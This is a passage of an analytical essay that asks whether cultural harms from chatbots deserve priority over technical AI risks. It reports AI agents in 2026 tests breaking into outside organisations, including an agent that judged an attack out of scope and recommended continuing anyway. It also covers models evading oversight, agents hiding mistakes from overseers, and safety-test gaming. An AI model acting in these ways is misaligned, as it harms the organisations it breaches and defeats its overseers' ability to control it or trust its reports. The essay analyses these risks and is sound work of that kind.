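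Friendships between people in different towns and the use of rival chatbots would make any effect look smaller than it is. The company would also replace its model during the trial, so it would have to release each new model in two versions, with and without the training for variety. Only a company with very many users could run such a trial, but independent researchers could choose the measures in advance and publish the results whatever they were.

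### Who should correct a culture?

Correcting cultural harm through a chatbot gives its developer more cultural power. Someone has to decide which answers count as different, which opinions deserve a hearing and when agreement becomes flattery. In Anthropic's sycophancy training, for example, one Claude model graded another against a document Anthropic wrote. A company that can make a billion people's conversations more varied can use the same methods to favour its own views.

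Developers' choices of data and ratings already influence what the model says, so leaving it alone doesn't avoid the problem. But a deliberate programme to improve people's values differs from an unplanned slant, because a company that believes it is correcting a harm may be more confident in its choices and less willing to reverse them.

One remedy is to have many models from different makers. Ghosh and colleagues describe a system in which a general model draws on smaller ones trained on the writings of particular communities. This spreads influence more widely if the communities control their own models, but a company that selects the communities and combines their answers keeps much of its power. Rival companies provide only a limited check while their models give such similar answers.

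Users could also choose a chatbot's values and manner. That would reduce the developer's control, but many people might choose one that agrees with them and hear less criticism. As a compromise, a company could let users change the tone and perspective while keeping the same standard of factual accuracy for everyone.

Public rules would make the decisions more accountable, since citizens can challenge a law in court or vote out the people who passed it. Sahoo's assemblies go further by giving citizens direct authority. But a government with the power to require cultural balance could define balance as agreement with its own views. This danger is greatest where courts and elections are weak. In those places, a company's independence might protect people better than public control would.

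Some remedies require much less cultural judgement than others. A regulator can require companies to give access to data, publish trial results and give notice of major changes without deciding how people should live. Training a chatbot to stop endorsing false claims requires a standard of evidence, but no view about family duty or religion. Choosing the right mixture of values for a whole society requires far more judgement, and there is no evidence yet that anyone can do it well.

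## Should these harms come before the technical risks of model behaviour?

Technical risks have the stronger claim to priority overall, because the worst of them could kill billions of people or permanently end human control. But where the next researcher, pound or rule should go depends on how much one more would achieve, and that may be more in a small, neglected field than in one where thousands of people already work.

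The right priority may also differ for funding, research and regulation. Funders can spend money on any problem, but researchers have particular skills, and a rule has to cover something a regulator can check.

### Both kinds of risk have a present and a future

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial and cites it as an example of critics' calls to set existential risk aside in favour of immediate harms. AI agents caused real security incidents in 2026, so these critics can no longer contrast real social harms with hypothetical technical risks.

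In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models left their test environment during a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the solution to the test, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026). That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both said their models had hacked real organisations during safety tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of them as critical but had taken months to discover them.

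California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the July attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That number comes from one side of a lawsuit, and OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. OpenAI may be right to complain about being singled out, but its reply also suggests that the problem is widespread.

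The incidents are much weaker evidence that people could lose control of AI altogether. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the July test, and the models were pursuing a task that people had given them. But the incidents did show that a model can cross a boundary it has identified in its own reasoning. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an agent that wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then recommended continuing because the task was impossible and other agents were taking part.

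Both kinds of risk therefore include effects that people have observed and much larger ones that they can only forecast:

| | Already observed | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Technical risk | Models broke into real organisations during tests | People permanently lose control of AI |
| Cultural harm | Flattering chatbots made people less willing to apologise | False beliefs become impossible to dislodge |

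Comparing present flattery with possible future extinction, or present break-ins with a possible future loss of shared values, favours whichever side has the better evidence or the worse outcome. A fair comparison has to consider both present and possible future harms on each side.

American states have already acted on harms to chatbot users as well as on rogue agents. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). That case concerns deception and harm to individual users, which courts are used to handling. Neither it nor the action on rogue agents addresses slow changes in a population's norms.

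### What would an aligned model solve?

People often call work on technical risks "alignment", but researchers use this word for different goals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three:

- Task reliability means that the AI does what its developers or users want.
- Social judiciousness means that the AI does not create or worsen undesirable trends in the society that uses it.
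- Takeover avoidance means that the AI does not work towards undesirable outcomes in the real world, such as taking control from people.

A system can achieve one of these goals and fail another. A recommender system that maximises clicks may do what its designers want while making society less cohesive. Progress towards one goal can set back another. Training a chatbot to make fewer false statements makes it more reliable and reduces misinformation, but Jha and colleagues point out that people worried about an AI takeover may object, because the same training could make an AI more competent and so better at evading oversight. Funders of "alignment" should therefore ask which kind of alignment their money will support.

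A perfectly obedient model could still do cultural damage, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue. Methods for making AI obey also help whoever controls it, including a company that wants its customers to spend longer chatting. To judge whether such a method will help people, a researcher needs some idea of who will use it and for what.

This is a good reason to study society as well as models, but it doesn't justify abandoning technical work. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses need rules that make staff use containment equipment, but they still need the equipment.

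Großmann argues more broadly against relying on alignment. He says nobody can define it well because people's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI itself. If chatbots made people more comfortable with letting AI decide things for them, a model that had once overstepped would later seem aligned even though it hadn't changed. By this argument, cultural influence is also a problem for technical safety, since it can alter the standard by which developers judge their models.

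He also argues that no general method can guarantee alignment. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can check every sufficiently general program for every interesting property. This is a worst-case result, and Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow goals under restricted conditions. But he adds that rare failures become common with enough use. A model that fails once in ten million uses will fail 100 times a day, on average, if people use it a billion times a day.

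Even aligned systems may behave badly together. In one study that Großmann describes, groups of agents built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, conformity drove populations of agents towards the opposite of each agent's default position. He concedes that no such study established that the individual agents started out perfectly aligned.

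Großmann concludes that society should invest now in becoming more resilient to harm from AI, instead of waiting for a solution that may never come. His argument supports some spending on resilience, but it doesn't show that cultural harms should come first. If alignment can't be guaranteed, a technical catastrophe is more likely, and someone could just as reasonably conclude that governments should stop companies from building more capable AI. Alignment also doesn't become less important just because it isn't sufficient, in the same way that carmakers should still work on brakes even though brakes don't prevent every road accident.

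### Severity and reversibility

The best reason to put technical risks first is that their worst outcomes would be irreversible. People can learn from most mistakes and do better next time, but they could not do so after extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Most of the cultural effects that researchers have measured are easier to undo. OpenAI withdrew its most flattering model within days, and speakers dropped "delve" after the press made fun of it.

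Supporters of cultural work can reply that some cultural losses are permanent too, as when a language loses its last speakers. Gradual disempowerment could also be permanent, but preventing it would take technical work on controlling AI systems as well as work on institutions and culture.

A reversible harm can also last a long time if nobody notices it. If a change lowers a society's well-being by 2 units a year and people correct it after ten years, the total loss is 20 units. If nobody notices it for fifty years, the loss is 100. This is a good reason to monitor cultural change even if most of it could be reversed. A long delay doesn't make the harm comparable to extinction, though, because people could still correct it.

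### Likelihood

Nobody can calculate the chance of either kind of catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers, published in 2018, in which the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. That figure summarises guesses made before chatbots like ChatGPT existed.

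Some cultural influence is almost certain, since people already pick up words and opinions from chatbots. Serious harm to a population from that influence is much less certain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who want more work on social risks, acknowledge that researchers still lack population-level studies of how chatbots change collective beliefs and public argument.

Forecasts of cultural damage and of permanent loss of control both assume several steps beyond what happened in a test, so people who call one speculative should apply the same standard to the other. For a laboratory result to lead to a damaged culture, the influence would have to persist outside the experiment, push many people in the same direction, spread to others and survive attempts to correct it. For a break-in during a test to lead to a permanent loss of control, a model would have to escape for good, gain resources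 and resist every attempt to stop it.

The overall effect of chatbots on culture could be good, whereas few people think that losing control of AI would turn out well. Chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Because cultural effects could be good or bad, the expected harm is smaller, but researchers have more to find out: the direction of the effects as well as their size.

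### Would a confused society handle AI badly?

If chatbots damage people's ability to reason together, other risks become harder to manage. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI could weaken the public consensus and regulatory enforcement that governments need to control more advanced AI. Voters who no longer agree on basic facts may not support a safety law, and officials who get all their advice from similar models may all overlook the same danger.

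The best argument for giving cultural harms a higher priority than their direct damage would justify is that they could help to cause a catastrophe by weakening society's ability to deal with AI. However, no study has measured how much chatbots affect that ability. California sued OpenAI within four months of the July 2026 attack, which is mildly reassuring evidence that one institution could still respond, though it doesn't show how well or for how long.

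Technical work on honesty might also strengthen the institutions that safety depends on, because chatbots that gave accurate, balanced answers could improve public debate about AI.

Some people think societies will adapt without special help. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a version of this view inspired by the economist Friedrich Hayek, in which norms, markets and habits of trust adjust gradually without a central plan. Institutions did eventually develop new procedures for the printing press and the internet. The researchers reply that with AI, institutions have years to adapt instead of decades.

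Companies may also have reasons to correct some problems themselves. A model that keeps suggesting the same ideas is not very useful for scientific discovery, so developers have an incentive to make its answers more varied. But government offices, hospitals and banks often prefer predictable, cautious language. Market pressure might therefore make AI research assistants more original but leave everyday advice as uniform as before.

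### What can't wait?

The urgency of technical work depends on how quickly AI improves. In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) says that if language models stopped improving within a year or so, he would advise researchers to concentrate on harms close to those of today. If within two years they could do any task a person can, he would put more emphasis on long-term risks. In November 2025, Carlini, who works at Anthropic, thought both outcomes were plausible.

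Progress in the following year makes the first future less likely. AI has proved major mathematical conjectures, and models have broken into outside systems that developers never meant them to reach. Reading models' written reasoning is also becoming a less informative way to oversee them. OpenAI said that the reasoning of its Astra model revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour, according to Fortune (2026). If developers have to solve such problems before models become too capable to control, they could lose the chance by postponing the work.

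Part of the cultural research is also urgent because it depends on data about what people were like before they used chatbots, which researchers can't collect afterwards. Without that data, they can't tell whether chatbots have changed people. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, so groups that have had little contact with chatbots are getting harder to find.

Researchers could start now, at modest cost, to record how people in many places speak, settle quarrels and explain their values, and store the records for later comparison. The collection would be useful even if conversational AI's effects on culture turned out to be harmless. Most of the analysis could wait, so the work would not require moving a large share of safety funding away from technical risks.

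### Neglect and tractability

Few AI safety papers study cultural harms, which suggests that one more researcher could make important discoveries. But few safety papers directly study the best-known catastrophic risks either, and much of the best research on culture comes from other disciplines. Psychologists and economists can often do this research better than a computer scientist with no training in surveys or experiments.

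Other disciplines can't do all of this work, though. A psychologist can show that flattery makes people less willing to apologise, but only someone who can train a large model can compare ways of reducing the flattery. AI companies also control most of the data. A safety researcher at such a company may therefore contribute more to the study of cultural harm than another academic psychologist.

Progress on cultural harms is also harder to measure than progress on technical ones, but a model can pass a safety test without being safe. Großmann cites a study in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, so their scores may have made them look safer than they were.

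The case for putting technical risks first is stronger when deciding which rule to make next. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune in September 2026 that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover OpenAI's incidents. A law could require companies to report any break-in by one of their models, and a regulator could usually tell whether one had happened. A regulator has no comparable way to check whether a company has broken a rule against making society more uniform. Rules on access to data are more practical for addressing cultural harm, because they would let researchers look for changes before lawmakers decided which ones to forbid.

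### An invented calculation

A simple calculation shows how the smaller problem can deserve the next researcher. Every number in it is invented.

Suppose a technical catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and would do 100 units of damage, while serious cultural harm has a 50% chance and would do 2 units. The expected damage is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for the catastrophe and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the cultural harm. If one more researcher could remove the same fraction of either risk, technical work would be five times as valuable.

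Now suppose that 1,000 people work on the technical risk and 100 on the cultural one, and that because of this difference a newcomer could remove 0.1% of the technical risk or 1% of the cultural risk. The gain is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 from technical work and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 from cultural work. The next researcher should therefore work on cultural harm, even though the technical risk is still five times as large.

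This advantage shrinks as more people move. If the fraction of a risk that a newcomer can remove is inversely proportional to the number of people already working on it, the two gains become equal with about 917 people on the technical risk and 183 on the cultural one, so about 83 people should switch. Cultural harm would then have a sixth of the researchers, which is also its share of the expected damage.

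The calculation so far treats the two risks as independent. Suppose instead that the chance of a technical catastrophe is 6% in a society with serious cultural harm and 4% in one without it, which still averages 5%. Preventing the cultural harm would then reduce expected damage by 2 instead of 1, because it would also lower the expected damage from a catastrophe from 5 to 4. A newcomer would need to achieve only two and a half times as much in the cultural field, instead of five times, for the two choices to be equal.

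Other assumptions can reverse the result. If someone counts the loss of future generations and puts the damage from a catastrophe at 1,000 units, the newcomer's gain from technical work would be 0.05, five times the gain from cultural work. If someone keeps the original damage figure but puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, the technical gain would fall to 0.0005, a twentieth of the cultural gain.

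The tenfold advantage is also a guess. A field may be empty because nobody has thought of it, in which case a newcomer could find a lot quickly, or because many capable people looked at it and saw no way to make progress. Before moving dozens of people, funders could find out which by paying for a few small projects and comparing the results with those of similar technical projects.

### Do the two kinds of work compete?

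Carlini compares the dispute to a protest outside a coal-fired power station. People who live nearby object to the soot and people from further away object to climate change, but both groups want less coal burned. He thinks researchers worried about present harms from AI and those worried about future harms should likewise see one another as allies.

He gives three reasons why work on these harms competes less with work on technical risks than people assume. First, he wants to recruit researchers who are making models more capable, so one kind of safety work can grow without taking people from the other. At a conference on language models in 2025, he counted about 80% of papers as attempts to improve the models and at most 20% as related to safety. Second, researchers have different skills and interests, so each would do better work on some problems than on others. Third, so little sensible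 safety work has been done that progress on one harm currently tends to help with others.

These reasons apply to some decisions more than others. An experienced specialist in computer security can't easily become an anthropologist, but a student choosing a first research topic could choose either field. A foundation with £10 million can't spend the same money on two projects. Governments can pass more than one law, but they have limited time to write and debate them.

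Carlini also expects some conflicts later. For example, someone who thinks AI may kill everyone might want every computer chip to report its calculations to a government, which someone who doubts that danger would see as mass surveillance with little benefit. Such a measure could also do cultural harm by making people afraid to explore unpopular ideas.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants five headlines about AI's existential risks. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or benefits, or no headlines. Participants then rated the risks, including how likely each was and how much it would matter if it happened.

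The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, did not reproduce this drop. The estimated effect there was a rise of 0.11 points, and the reported figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4.

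In the study, people were more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* uses the study to argue that claims that one AI worry distracts from another are usually false.

The study is good evidence about the short-term effect of headlines on opinions, but it can't show their effect on budgets or laws. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could be very worried about all of them, whereas a minister or a foundation has to choose. They also read for only a few minutes, while news coverage can continue for years.

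Extinction was much in the news in 2023. This attention did not stop work on social harms, though it did take up much of the agenda at one important meeting. President Biden's executive order on AI that October also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The following month, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit, three of the four discussions about risk concerned extreme dangers, and only one covered subjects such as democracy and fairness.

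Focusing on present harms may even help win support for action on larger risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not led to lasting public campaigns. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for an approach based on nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. But voters who want protection from flattering chatbots may not support limits on experimental agents, and a law written to address flattery might not cover those agents.

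Sycophancy is the clearest case of a problem that both groups have reason to work on. Developers reward answers that people like because they can't directly reward good judgement. Großmann cites experiments in which training a model harder on an imperfect score first improved its true performance and then made it worse. The same mechanism could produce a chatbot that flatters its users or an agent that satisfies its overseers by hiding its mistakes. A method for detecting when a higher score no longer meant better performance would be useful in both cases.

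Problems with the same cause may still need different solutions. Developers could stop an AI agent from hiding its mistakes, and it could still give a billion people the same advice. They could also make a chatbot's answers more varied without making it safer to connect to a bank's computers. A joint project on sycophancy would be a sensible use of money, but it would leave much of the work on homogenisation and loss of control undone.

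### Disagreements of fact and of value

People who rank these risks differently often disagree about whether AI could become uncontrollable. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) identifies this as one of the main differences between researchers associated with AI ethics and those associated with alignment. Ethics researchers tend to think that uncontrollable AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, while alignment researchers tend to think it will eventually be possible. Much of their disagreement about urgency, money and regulation follows from this.

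Evidence could narrow the gap between sceptics and people who fear an AI takeover. If agents kept crossing boundaries with all their safeguards switched on, and resisted attempts to stop them, sceptics would have good reason to raise their estimates of the risk. If more capable models became steadily easier to control, people who fear a takeover should lower theirs. Evidence about culture matters just as much to the ranking. The case for cultural work would be stronger if long studies found lasting changes in people who had never used a chatbot, and weaker if large studies found none.

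Carlini recommends deciding in advance what evidence would change one's mind. A funder could commit to doubling its spending on cultural research if a large trial found that a chatbot's influence spread from users to their neighbours, and to cutting that spending if several such trials found no spread. Without such a commitment, both sides can treat every new result as support for the priority they already had.

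Even if the two camps agreed on the facts, they would still disagree about values. Bristow and colleagues describe the alignment camp as mainly utilitarian, meaning that it tries to protect the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations. They describe the ethics camp as giving more weight to equality or to people who are already badly off. If trillions of people could live in the future, even a tiny chance of extinction may outweigh any present harm. Someone who thinks we owe more to people alive today, or who distrusts such large numbers, may reach a different conclusion from the same probabilities.

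Caring most about disadvantaged people doesn't automatically put cultural harms first. A slight loss of variety in everyone's vocabulary hurts nobody much, while an attack on hospital computers could hurt poor patients most. On this view, the cultural harms that most deserve priority are those to groups with the most to lose, such as speakers of small languages whose traditions chatbots describe from the outside, or lonely people who have nobody to contradict a flattering chatbot.
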